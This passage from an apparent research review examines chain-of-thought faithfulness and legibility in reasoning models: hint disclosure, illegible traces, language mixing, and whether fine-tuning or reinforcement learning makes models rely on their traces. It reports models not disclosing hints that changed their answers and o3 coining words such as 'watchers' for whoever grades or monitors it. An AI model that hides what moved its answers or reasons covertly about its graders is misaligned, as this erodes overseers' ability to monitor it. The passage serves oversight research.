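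A trace that revealed the answer in its first line would score very well on this measure, so the team added a second score for how evenly the help is spread. They record where in each trace the weak model first gets the answer right, then calculate the entropy of those points, scaled from 0 to 1. The score is 1 if the points are spread equally across the four quarters of the traces and 0 if they all fall in the last quarter.

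The paper tested twelve open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. Across the models, accuracy had only a weak negative correlation with the main score (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, was the most accurate but came eleventh on the main score, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were close behind in accuracy and came first and third. The paper's summary therefore overstates the result when it says that the best-performing models rank lowest.

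Longer traces tended to score higher. Adjusting for length left most of the ranking unchanged, as did removing everything in the trace after the answer first appeared.

The team tested whether the score matters for oversight by having weak models look for wrong answers among the traces. On mathematics, the models with more helpful traces were easier to check. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because the weak models didn't know enough to spot a false statement.

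Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, who may want something different. R1's long traces helped weak models a good deal, but the people in Bhambri and colleagues' study rated them poorly, so "more readable" can mean different things for different readers.

### Weaknesses of the tests

Editing a trace can create text that the model would never have written. When the model then changes its answer, the cause may be the unusual text rather than the missing content. The rows of dots and o4-mini's odd scores on single sentences both raise this doubt. The problem could also bias a comparison between training methods. A model trained to imitate tidy worked solutions might change its answer when a step is missing, while a model whose own traces often contain false starts might not, even if both normally relied on their traces equally.

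Researchers also lack access to some traces. Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading closed models because their developers release only summaries of the traces. Basu and Chakraborty included closed models but could delete only the steps shown to users. If a hidden trace came before those steps, the score applies to the visible explanation, not to the text in which the model worked out its answer.

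Planted hints are artificial, and results depend on how they are worded. A model might mention a professor's opinion but omit a subtler influence, or treat an obvious hint as part of the question. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier hint tests were unrealistic, and they built some tests from more natural material. In one, the model diagnoses a patient from medical records, with or without the patient's opinion of what is wrong.

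Methods of judging traces also differ in what they count as disclosure. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the traces for 10,276 answers that had changed to match a hint. A search for set phrases found disclosure in 74.4% of the traces. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models checked the traces in which the search had found none. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found disclosure in 69.7%.

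The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. In 883 of 2,034 such cases, the search and panel found disclosure where Claude did not, and the reverse happened only twice. A trace might include "the professor suggests D, but let me work it out" and then end with D as the answer. This mentions the hint without stating that the model followed it, so whether it counts as disclosure depends on the definition.

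DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 94.8% according to the search and panel and 74.8% according to Claude, while Chen and colleagues had reported 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026), which also has the 74.8% figure, suggests that its hints were more explicit than Chen and colleagues', that its judge counted more as disclosure, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. Disclosure rates from different studies therefore can't be compared.

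The choice of judge also changes which model ranks first. The search and panel ranked Qwen3.5-27B first and OLMo-3.1-32B ninth among Young's twelve models, while Claude ranked them seventh and third.

Rankings differ even more between kinds of test. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest disclosure rate in Young's study when Claude was the judge, while R1 was fifth. But it scored close to zero on Basu and Chakraborty's step score, and ranked next to last for helping weaker models, where R1 ranked third. These results are compatible, because a model can admit to using a hint on one question and write steps it doesn't need on the next. But the differences make it easy for someone who favours one training method to find a test on which it ranks higher.

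## Does reward-only training make traces unreadable?

When training rewards only correct answers, the wording of the trace is free to change, though it may change little in practice. DeepSeek-AI said R1-Zero was hard to read but gave no figures. Other researchers have since scored traces for legibility, counted switches between languages and tracked individual words through training. Their results support a gradual drift in wording more than a collapse into gibberish. The best-known report of gibberish was due in large part to a faulty copy of the model.

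### Gibberish in open models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared traces from 14 models. R1-Zero, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then returned to coherent text for the final answer. Claude models wrote more legible traces. Legibility fell as questions got harder, and within a family of models trained the same way, larger models tended to write less legible traces.

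The main R1 test used 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, without their multiple-choice options. The model answered each question three times, and GPT-4o rated every trace for illegibility, with higher scores for less legible text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78 and the models distilled from R1 about 3.3.

Even at face value, these scores are weak evidence that guidance helps. R1's training included a cold start, a language reward and filtering for readability, yet it scored only 0.29 better than R1-Zero, and R1's scores had a standard deviation of 2.13. The distilled models learned entirely by imitation and did better, but they are also much smaller than R1.

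The scores turned out to depend on which company hosted the model. Anyone can download R1, so many companies host copies of it. Jose used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to those companies, and all the requests for the main R1 test went to a host called Targon. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had used R1 a good deal and found its traces long but fluent. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code and changed only the host, from Targon to Novita.

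| Host | Mean illegibility | Traces scoring 3 or more (%) | Traces scoring 7 or more (%) | Correct (%) | Partly correct (%) | Incorrect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 79.3 | 20.3 | 36.6 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| Novita (re-run) | 2.3 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 | 30.8 | 28.8 |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. Only three scored 5, and GPT-4o's complaints about those were of convoluted chemical names and repetitive explanations.

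The re-run is persuasive because Novita's answers were more accurate than Targon's, especially where Targon's traces had been worst. On the questions whose Targon traces averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. If Targon had been running R1 properly and Novita had just been tidying its text, Novita's answers should have been no better. Both hosts apparently stored the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. Nostalgebraist concludes that Targon's copy was probably damaged. This can no longer be checked directly against DeepSeek's own copy, because the company has stopped offering R1 through its service.

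In a reply, Jose found the re-run convincing and accepted that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. Jose added that the grader had inflated some scores for text that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and further limits to using a language model as the judge.

Jose still defends the finding that models make some use of the illegible text. When Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the model answer from what was left, accuracy fell by 53%. The re-run doesn't contradict that finding, since garbled text could be less useful than readable text but more useful than no text. Nostalgebraist accepts the distinction but suspects that Targon's gibberish was close to useless.

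The 53% figure is also weak evidence because cutting a trace short removes working of every kind. Length confounded a similar test in which QwQ answered from complete traces. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that QwQ answered correctly more often from the more illegible traces, but that the link disappeared after adjusting for length. In a separate test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall correlation between legibility and accuracy, though many individual questions showed a positive or negative one.

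These results don't establish how readable R1-Zero is. R1 is a guided model, so its score, whether 4.3 or 2.3, doesn't isolate the effect of reward-only training. The re-run didn't cover R1-Zero or QwQ, so R1-Zero's 4.59 remains unconfirmed. Jose thinks QwQ's results depend less on the host, but he isn't confident of it.

The best independent evidence about R1-Zero is the impression of testers who found almost no incoherence on visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) concludes from this that a model doesn't need example traces to reason legibly in subjects where a program can check the answers. R1-Zero solved 14% of the puzzles and R1 solved 15.8%, but R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 6,000 for R1, so a reader had nearly twice as much to get through even if every sentence was clear. ARC Prize also expects examples to matter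 more for reasoning across many subjects, which could explain why people who tried R1-Zero on other tasks complained.

### Switching between languages

Language mixing is easier to count than gibberish. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems, in English and Chinese versions, to models from successive stages of training. They ignored formulas and counted a switch wherever the surrounding text changed from one language to the other. The reasoning models hardly ever switched on the English versions. The table gives the results for the Chinese versions.

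| Model | Training after the base model | Traces with a switch (%) | Switches per trace | Text not in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and human preferences | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4 | 7.22 | 4.28 |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2 | 6.20 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and human preferences | 8.4 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
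| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with guidance | 27.1 | 4.39 | 0.38 |

Li and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning on answers introduces language mixing, while supervised fine-tuning and preference training suppress it. The Qwen models fit this well. But the models trained with reinforcement learning had usually been through other training too, so the team calls its claim preliminary.

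DeepSeek's R1-Zero, however, switched languages in fewer of its traces than R1, the opposite of what one would expect from DeepSeek-AI's account. The team that tested the models suggests this may be because it generated text by always taking the most probable next token instead of sampling. It also accessed the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, as Jose did, so a faulty host is another possible cause.

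R1-Zero rarely switched languages, but it wrote more than twice as large a share of its text in the wrong language as R1 did (last column of the table). R1 mostly switched for a word or two and then switched back. R1's language reward would barely penalize this, because it measures the share of words in the target language. A trace with 0.38% of its text in another language loses only about 0.004 of a possible 1, however many switches it contains. R1's training therefore discouraged long passages in the wrong language but put almost no pressure on single words.

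Switching languages for a single word may not trouble a bilingual reader much. In QwQ-32B-Preview's traces, the most common kind of switch was a short phrase. For example, the model used the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. The English word takes one token, while its usual Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". When it was stuck, it sometimes switched entirely to English, but often still failed to solve the problem.

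Li and colleagues examined saved copies of a small model from successive points in its reinforcement learning to see when language mixing appears. The share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 66% after 400 steps, 86% after 1,200 and 100% by 1,800. GRPO could produce this rise even if switching languages did nothing to improve the responses. At the start, responses with a switch earned an average reward of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for those without. Because GRPO gives every token in a response the same score, it would have reinforced the switches in successful responses along with everything else in them.

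This run is weaker evidence than the steep rise suggests. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each may come from as few as 64 responses. The advantage of mixed responses reversed at step 1,200, although the team calls it consistent. The questions were in English, and the larger distilled models in the main comparison never mixed languages on English questions, so this model may be unusual. It also began as a distilled copy of R1, so the run shows how reinforcement learning can change a guided model's habits but is only indirect evidence about training from a base model. The result does agree with DeepSeek-AI's own experiment, in which language consistency fell when it wasn't rewarded.

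### What one language costs

If mixing languages helped models reason, preventing it to make traces readable would reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this by preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English words when the question was in Chinese. Accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about 91%, but on 118 problems from the Chinese university entrance examination, the ban raised accuracy. The team suggests that the model handles those problems better in Chinese but habitually switches to English.

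They also tested language switches one at a time, by blocking a switch the model was about to make or forcing one where either language was likely, then checking whether the final answer changed. On the examination problems, 76% of 2,670 switches made no difference to whether the answer was right, while 14% helped and 10% hurt. When a small classifier decided which switches to allow, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the 500 problems and 2.9 on the examination problems, though results varied widely between trials. These results don't fully support the paper's description of mixing as a deliberate strategy, since a few switches are useful but most look like harmless habit.

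A ban on English is also a harsh test, because the model had learned to reason with both languages and the ban removed one mid-sentence. The team acknowledges that this alone could lower accuracy. DeepSeek-AI's language reward gave a model time to adapt during training, and its scores barely fell. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of mixing on performance as still debated. On present evidence, a developer can keep traces in one language with little loss of accuracy, at least for mathematics, if the model learns to do so during training.

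### OpenAI's o3

Some of the strangest published traces come from o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They contain words such as "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "disclaim" where they make no sense, sometimes over and over. OpenAI releases only samples of its models' raw traces, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments done on R1.

OpenAI's researchers, however, can follow the wording through training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines o3 at several points during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. It tracks the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in five test scenarios. The model seldom used these words early on. As training continued, it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading it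 from outside the task's scenario.

"Redwood" seems to have taken on a broader meaning too. METR, which evaluates AI models, had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but wrongly named other organisations, such as Redwood Research, as running it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest this may not be a simple mistake, because GPT-5 seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. In their own five scenarios, the model they tracked wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

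This kind of drift is easy to miss. Suppose a trace for the ticket problem contained the sentence "The watchers want £49." The sentence is short and grammatical, and a grader might give the trace full marks for legibility. But a reader who thought the watchers were people in the ticket queue would miss that the model was thinking about how its answer would be graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they needed extensive manual reading to find these terms, while the words that o3 repeats senselessly are easy to find by comparing their frequency with their frequency in ordinary web text.

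These results follow one model over time, so they are stronger evidence of drift than a comparison between different companies' models. They still don't isolate the effect of reward-only training. OpenAI has not published o3's full training method, so outsiders don't know what examples shaped its traces before this stage, and there was no parallel run with different rewards.

The repeated nonsense seems to have a different origin. According to *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" are relatively infrequent in o3's traces from before alignment training, but not in the final model's traces. Bronson Schoen, first author of OpenAI's study, was surprised by the increase and attributes it to safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on the traces themselves. If Schoen is right, guidance made o3's traces less readable.

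The comparison rests on a limited set of published traces, and safety training may have changed several things at once. Safety training also didn't introduce the odd vocabulary, since the samples that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published from late in the earlier stage already include "They can inspect vantage of conversation" and a stray "makes illusions". Most likely, reinforcement learning introduced this vocabulary and safety training made the problem much worse. Either way, training on the trace does not make it more readable unless the examples or rewards favour readable text.

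### Whether drift is the default

Researchers disagree about how much to generalise from o3. The pseudonymous writers nostalgebraist and 1a3orn see it as an outlier. Several developers have since produced more capable models whose traces, in these writers' experience, are much closer to ordinary English. They argue that if reinforcement learning naturally produced unreadable text, it should have appeared widely by now. They attribute o3's wording to details of its training and think better methods would have removed it without making the model less capable.

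1a3orn also argues that apparent shorthand can come from human text. On long logic puzzles, DeepSeek-V3.2's traces drop verbs and abbreviate names. Some of the abbreviations save no tokens, which suggests they aren't just an adaptation to the developer's length penalty. "Dog" is one token but "Dg" is two, and one abbreviated passage takes 92 tokens when it would take 89 with the names written out. The occasional Chinese also includes mistakes people make when typing on a phonetic keyboard. The model seems to be imitating hurried human notes. This is good evidence about where that shorthand comes from, but a reader may find it hard to follow whatever its origin.

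Schoen's claim is more modest than the one 1a3orn attacks. He expects that unless the developer prevents it, words will shift in meaning until the trace resembles private notes that only their writer can follow. He doesn't expect models to invent a new language. He points to Meta's experience with a coding model, where gibberish usually earned less reward and faded early in training, but could grow later when some garbled attempts succeeded. He also objects to treating every strange trace as a separate accident. Apollo Research, for instance, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, up from 0.016% in GPT-5.

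Claude is the hardest case to interpret. Its traces are readable, and Schoen suspects that Anthropic's training made them so, either directly or through habits carried over from its answers. Nostalgebraist had treated the Claude models from version 4.5 onwards as a counterexample, since Anthropic had said that it no longer rewarded their traces. They are a poor counterexample because Anthropic accidentally exposed some of those models' traces during training. But exposing traces is not the same as rewarding readable English, so the accident doesn't show why Claude's traces are readable.

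Nostalgebraist complains, with some justice, that Schoen's view risks being impossible to refute, because its supporters can count unreadable traces as evidence and attribute readable ones to guidance the developer hasn't disclosed. The opposing view has the same problem if its supporters can blame each unreadable trace on a badly designed training run. Comparing finished models won't resolve the dispute while developers keep their training methods private.

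The two sides disagree less about the value of guidance than they seem to. Nostalgebraist attributes the readable traces of newer Claude models to guided training. In this account, Anthropic first trained the models on traces from older ones, which gave them a readable style, and reinforcement learning did not change that style. The two sides still disagree about whether a readable start is enough, or whether the developer must keep rewarding readable text during reinforcement learning.

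DeepSeek-AI's language experiment favours continued rewards, since the model began with cleaned examples and its language consistency still fell. But the experiment covered only one small model and one narrow property of the text. A stronger test would be to train copies of the same base model on the same questions, with and without readable starting examples and with and without a continuing reward, and have people read the traces at regular intervals. Those readers would need to check what recurring words refer to, because a fluency rating alone would miss unclear uses of words such as "watchers".

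## Does a start from worked examples make models rely on their traces?

Worked examples can make a trace readable, and they can also show a model how to solve a problem in writing. A model that works this way should depend on what it writes. In the most direct test so far, Yu and colleagues found that a small model relied on its traces much more after training on a few dozen examples before reinforcement learning. Other researchers attribute greater reliance to reinforcement learning itself. There is also evidence that reliance depends less on the training method than on whether the model can do the task in writing.

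### Rewards alone on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues chose 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and mark. The tasks include counting letters, rotating a matrix and solving a small sudoku. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, on 20,000 puzzles of each kind using GRPO. The reward depended only on the answer, and traces were limited to 1,024 tokens.

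Reliance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency for an outside reader fell on 17. At the end of training, the reliance score was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with higher scores tended to end with higher scores (the correlation was 0.40 for reliance and 0.62 for sufficiency). This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly builds on what a model already tends to write.

Some of the low-scoring traces were almost empty. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, the whole trace was one sentence about needing to find the correct number for each cell. A Llama model of similar size ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

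To find out whether the model needed its traces, the team repeated the training with the same settings but told the model to answer immediately. On tasks where reliance and sufficiency had both ended below 0.15, the version that wrote traces was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the version that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. The model could therefore do without the trace where the scores were low. Unnatural text can't explain this result, because the control doesn't involve editing traces.

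Yu and colleagues infer that the model had in effect decided on its answer before it wrote the trace. But the answer to many of these puzzles is a grid or a matrix, which a model could instead work out while writing it, as the maze models could. Either way, the trace would not explain the answer.

But with rewards alone, both scores reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Training on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, also raised reliance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. On problems that the model couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning, a reward for correct answers was apparently enough to make it use its trace.

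Yu and colleagues describe the traces from the MATH run as clearer and more detailed, and publish an example for a problem that asks for the area between the lines *y* = |*x*| and *y* = 3 − |*x*|. The region is a square with an area of 4.5, but the trace describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. The model may have made two mistakes that cancelled out, or it may have estimated the answer first and then described a shape that fit it. A reader can't tell which from the trace or from a higher average reliance score, because an average doesn't show what happened on a single problem.

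### Adding examples

For the guided half of the experiment, the team picked eight tasks on which both scores had ended close to zero. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write example traces for these tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of the traces, then applied the same reinforcement learning as before. They left the final answers out of the fine-tuning because they wanted to teach the model a way of reasoning about the task rather than the task itself.

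| Example traces | Reliance after reinforcement learning | Sufficiency after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets.

The examples also changed the effect of reinforcement learning. Without them, reliance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during training, and sufficiency fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1. With them, both scores rose under the same training and reward. Rewarding correct answers seems to strengthen whatever method the model already uses to get them. A model with no workable written method will use some kind of shortcut, and its trace can deteriorate. When the examples have taught it such a method, the reward strengthens its use of the trace.

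The difference is clear in a task where the model applies a list of operations to a matrix. One trace from a model trained on rewards alone lists the operations (remove the third column, change every 8 to a 6, remove the second row, and so on) but never shows a matrix. The model therefore has to carry out all the operations without writing down any intermediate result.

After training on 64 worked examples and then reinforcement learning, the model starts its trace for another puzzle of this kind by copying the matrix, with rows 8 5 5 and 7 6 4. It reverses each row to get 5 5 8 and 4 6 7, then keeps the last two columns, which gives 5 8 and 6 7. A reader can check every step, and the model can use each new matrix to calculate the next.

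### Why the examples helped

Qwen2.5-3B was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment compares more guidance with less. It can't show how training with rewards alone would affect a base model like the one used to train R1-Zero.

The choice of tasks also limits the result. Yu and colleagues chose the eight tasks because rewards alone had failed to produce useful traces on them. A few of those low scores may have been due to chance, and a second run without examples might have scored slightly higher, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.05 to 0.4. The larger problem is that the experiment shows only that examples can restore a model's reliance on its traces after it has been lost, not whether they would increase reliance further on problems like those in MATH, where rewards alone had already raised it.

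Examples may also matter less for larger models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks when trained on rewards alone, and adding 8 or 64 examples raised them. The 7-billion-parameter model generally improved in sufficiency without any examples, although its reliance still ended close to zero on some tasks. The team did not try adding examples at that size because the model already performed well.

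The instructions given to o3-mini probably account for much of the gain in sufficiency. It was told to write clear steps that a student could learn from, and reasoning that would lead a verifier to the same answer. The sufficiency score uses a verifier to measure almost exactly that. It is useful, but not surprising, that the model learned the style the examples were designed to teach.

The instructions did not ask for reliance, so the rise in that score is more informative. But the examples were full worked solutions, and longer traces tended to score higher. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation with length was 0.70 for reliance and 0.59 for sufficiency. The team didn't try terse or untidy examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples' clarity from the effect of the method they contained. Puduppully and colleagues' results with partly jumbled text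 suggest that a small model can make good use of a method that people would struggle to read.

The improvement in accuracy suggests how the worked examples increased reliance on the traces. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which supervised fine-tuning supplies basic skills and reinforcement learning then refines them. If the examples taught Qwen2.5-3B to solve matrix puzzles in writing, its greater reliance would follow from that new ability. Other ways of teaching the ability should then also increase reliance, and Yu and colleagues raised both scores without examples by rewarding the scores directly.

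*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) provides good evidence for this explanation. In the task, a model follows four lettered items through a series of swaps between four boxes and writes out the full arrangement after each swap. Suppose the correct arrangement at some point is B, A, C, D. Xin changes it in the trace to C, A, B, D, and the next instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 2. A model that relies on its trace will write A, C, B, D, while one that has kept track internally will write A, B, C, D.

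Across 25 models, the share of answers that followed the edit correlated at 0.99 with the model's ability to track the boxes. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a model that can't track the boxes can't follow an edit correctly either. Xin therefore also looked separately at the problems that the model had tracked correctly up to the edit. The table compares Alibaba's Qwen3 models on those problems before and after post-training, meaning all training after the base model.

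| Parameters | Base model followed the edit (%) | Post-trained model followed the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 58.3 | 86.1 |
| 4 billion | 93.4 | 91.2 |
| 8 billion | 93.4 | 94.1 |
| 14 billion | 97.3 | 99.6 |

The only large gap between base and post-trained models is at 1.7 billion parameters, where the base model kept track correctly 53% of the time and the post-trained model 93%. From 4 billion upwards, post-training made almost no difference. The task also forces models to write out a trace, because without one, every capable model did no better than guessing once a problem had four or more swaps.

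Examples may still be necessary, because every prompt included three worked solutions in the required format. Even the base models had the kind of help that Yu and colleagues provided through fine-tuning. Xin also ran the post-trained models with their thinking mode off, so the results are weak evidence about the long traces those models normally write. Still, both studies fit the explanation that a model relies on its trace when it can't do the task without one and knows how to do the task in writing. Examples are one way to teach it how, and they matter most for a small model that wouldn't discover a method itself.

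### The case for crediting reinforcement learning

Basu and Chakraborty reach a very different conclusion. They measured necessity, the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and call reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their sample. The table gives necessity for some of their models and the training the study attributes to each.

| Model | Training, according to the study | Film reviews (%) | School mathematics (%) |
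|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 39.8 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion | Reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 92.5 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Thinking without reinforcement learning | 6.4 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking without reinforcement learning | not tested | 53.7 |
| Grok-4 with reasoning | Thinking without reinforcement learning | 1.4 | 15.7 |
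| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General-purpose | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Six small open models (average) | Not classified | 8 | 55 |

The comparison can't support the conclusion, mainly because the two DeepSeek-R1 models are distilled. Basu and Chakraborty list them in their methods section as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B. These models learned to reason by copying examples, so their scores of over 90% on mathematics favour guided training, if they favour either kind. However, the examples came from a model whose own training included a great deal of reinforcement learning. The contrast with DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because the distilled models started from other companies' models.

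OpenAI has not published o4-mini's full training recipe, so outsiders can't tell how much of its behaviour comes from supervised stages. xAI has not disclosed whether it used reinforcement learning for Grok-4's reasoning mode. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge this and say they classified Grok-4 by its behaviour. But its low score can't count as evidence that models trained without reinforcement learning score low, because the score helped determine the classification.

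The other results also fit the conclusion badly. Nemotron-Ultra did about as well on mathematics as o4-mini, even though the study puts it among the models without reinforcement learning. The small models averaged 55% on mathematics and 8% on film reviews. A small model probably needs to write out a sum but can judge a film review without writing out steps, so this gap would be expected if reliance depends on how hard the task is for the model.

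### Distilled models and their need for a trace

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared types of training more carefully. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on common sense, law-school logic, graduate-level science and similar subjects, and recorded each model's preferred answer before and after it wrote a trace. The trace changed the answer in 65% of cases for three models distilled from R1, 25% for three instruction-tuned models, and 24% for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, two reasoning models whose training included reinforcement learning.

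The distilled models' confidence in their final answer often jumped at the very end of the trace. The instruction-tuned models' confidence usually barely changed throughout the trace, except on the hardest science questions. Qwen3-32B mostly behaved like the instruction-tuned models, while QwQ-32B's confidence changed more, even when its answer stayed the same.

Learning from worked examples (distillation) appeared to make models rely far more on their traces than reinforcement learning did. But the distilled models also started out much less certain of the answer, and the instruction-tuned models often matched their final accuracy while making little use of a trace. So the distilled models needed to write out a trace to reach answers that similar models could give at once.

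Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest two reasons. The distilled models learned general procedures from R1's traces, and they had no later training on human preferences that might have pushed their traces towards what people like to read. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning on examples that always put a long trace before the answer made the models worse at answering immediately. Their answers would still depend on the traces, but partly because the models had become worse at answering without them. That dependence would not make the traces a better account of the reasoning.

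The low figure for the reasoning models doesn't mean their traces were useless, because when a trace did change the answer, it corrected a mistake more often than an instruction-tuned model's trace did. The reasoning models also aren't examples of reward-only training. Alibaba has not published QwQ-32B's full recipe, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues assume it resembles R1's, which included supervised stages.

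### Comparing stages of the same model

The best way to separate the effects of these stages is to test copies of one model saved after each stage. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, did this with two open model families, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B. They had o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each question. They then put this argument at the start of the model's trace and let the model continue.

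A model passes on a question if its outputs with and without the planted argument are both coherent, and the planted argument changes the conclusion of the trace or the answer. An output is coherent if its trace and answer support the same conclusion, or if it explains why the conclusion changed. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each version passed.

| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
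|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| SFT only | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | not tested |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone made little difference to MiMo's score and lowered Olmo's by about 4 points. Following it with reinforcement learning lowered both scores by more than 10 points. Han and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, which cover correctness and layout but not coherence. But reinforcement learning alone left MiMo's score almost unchanged, so the combination caused the drop. Yu and colleagues found the opposite, that examples followed by reinforcement learning gave the highest reliance.

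Much of the conflict may come from the scoring, which has the same weakness as Lanham and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes. A model fails the third condition if it ignores the planted argument, but it also fails if it spots the flaw in the argument, explains it and keeps its original conclusion.

Failures of this kind made up 69% of the total for MiMo with both stages and 38% for MiMo with reinforcement learning alone, or roughly 37 and 16 of every 100 questions. That gap is larger than the 12-point difference between their overall scores. Incoherent output after the planted argument was rarer in the model with both stages, at about 15 questions in 100 compared with 22. The extra training may have made MiMo better at catching mistakes, which would fit its especially low pass rate on mathematics, 7% compared with 34% for the reward-only version. The two versions also faced somewhat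 different questions, because the test excludes those on which the model already agrees with the flawed argument.

Olmo 3 is fully open, so it would allow a better-documented comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the training of each 7-billion-parameter version. The guided version learned from about 2.3 million traces written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then from about 200,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally from reinforcement learning. Four other versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of task. Han and colleagues did not test those four, so their Olmo results show what happens as guidance and rewards accumulate, but not how a guided model differs from a reward-only one.

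*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test on Olmo 3 at the same guided stages. A second model predicts Olmo's answer to a question similar to one Olmo has already answered, first without seeing Olmo's explanation of the earlier answer and then with it. The score is the gain in accuracy from seeing the explanation, as a share of the largest gain possible. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 10/30, or 33%.

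Olmo's scores rose through post-training at both 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest reasoning model scored highest, at 34.3%, after its final round of reinforcement learning. Only an extra round of supervised fine-tuning for the ordinary chat version lowered the score. The examples in that round had no reasoning traces, so the effect of supervised fine-tuning evidently depends on what the examples contain.

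Reinforcement learning lowered Olmo's score on Han and colleagues' test and raised it on Mayne and colleagues' test. These results are compatible, because a model can become harder to mislead with a planted argument while also becoming better at describing what usually guides its answers.

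## Does reward-only training make models disclose what moved their answers?

A reward for correct answers gives a model no direct reason to disclose or hide what influenced it. Suppose the stray note in the ticket problem gives £52 while the checking program has £49 on file. A model that follows the note loses the reward, so it learns to ignore the note, and soon there is no influence left to disclose. If the program also has £52 on file, following the note earns the reward whether or not the trace mentions it. In both cases, training can change disclosure only as a side effect.

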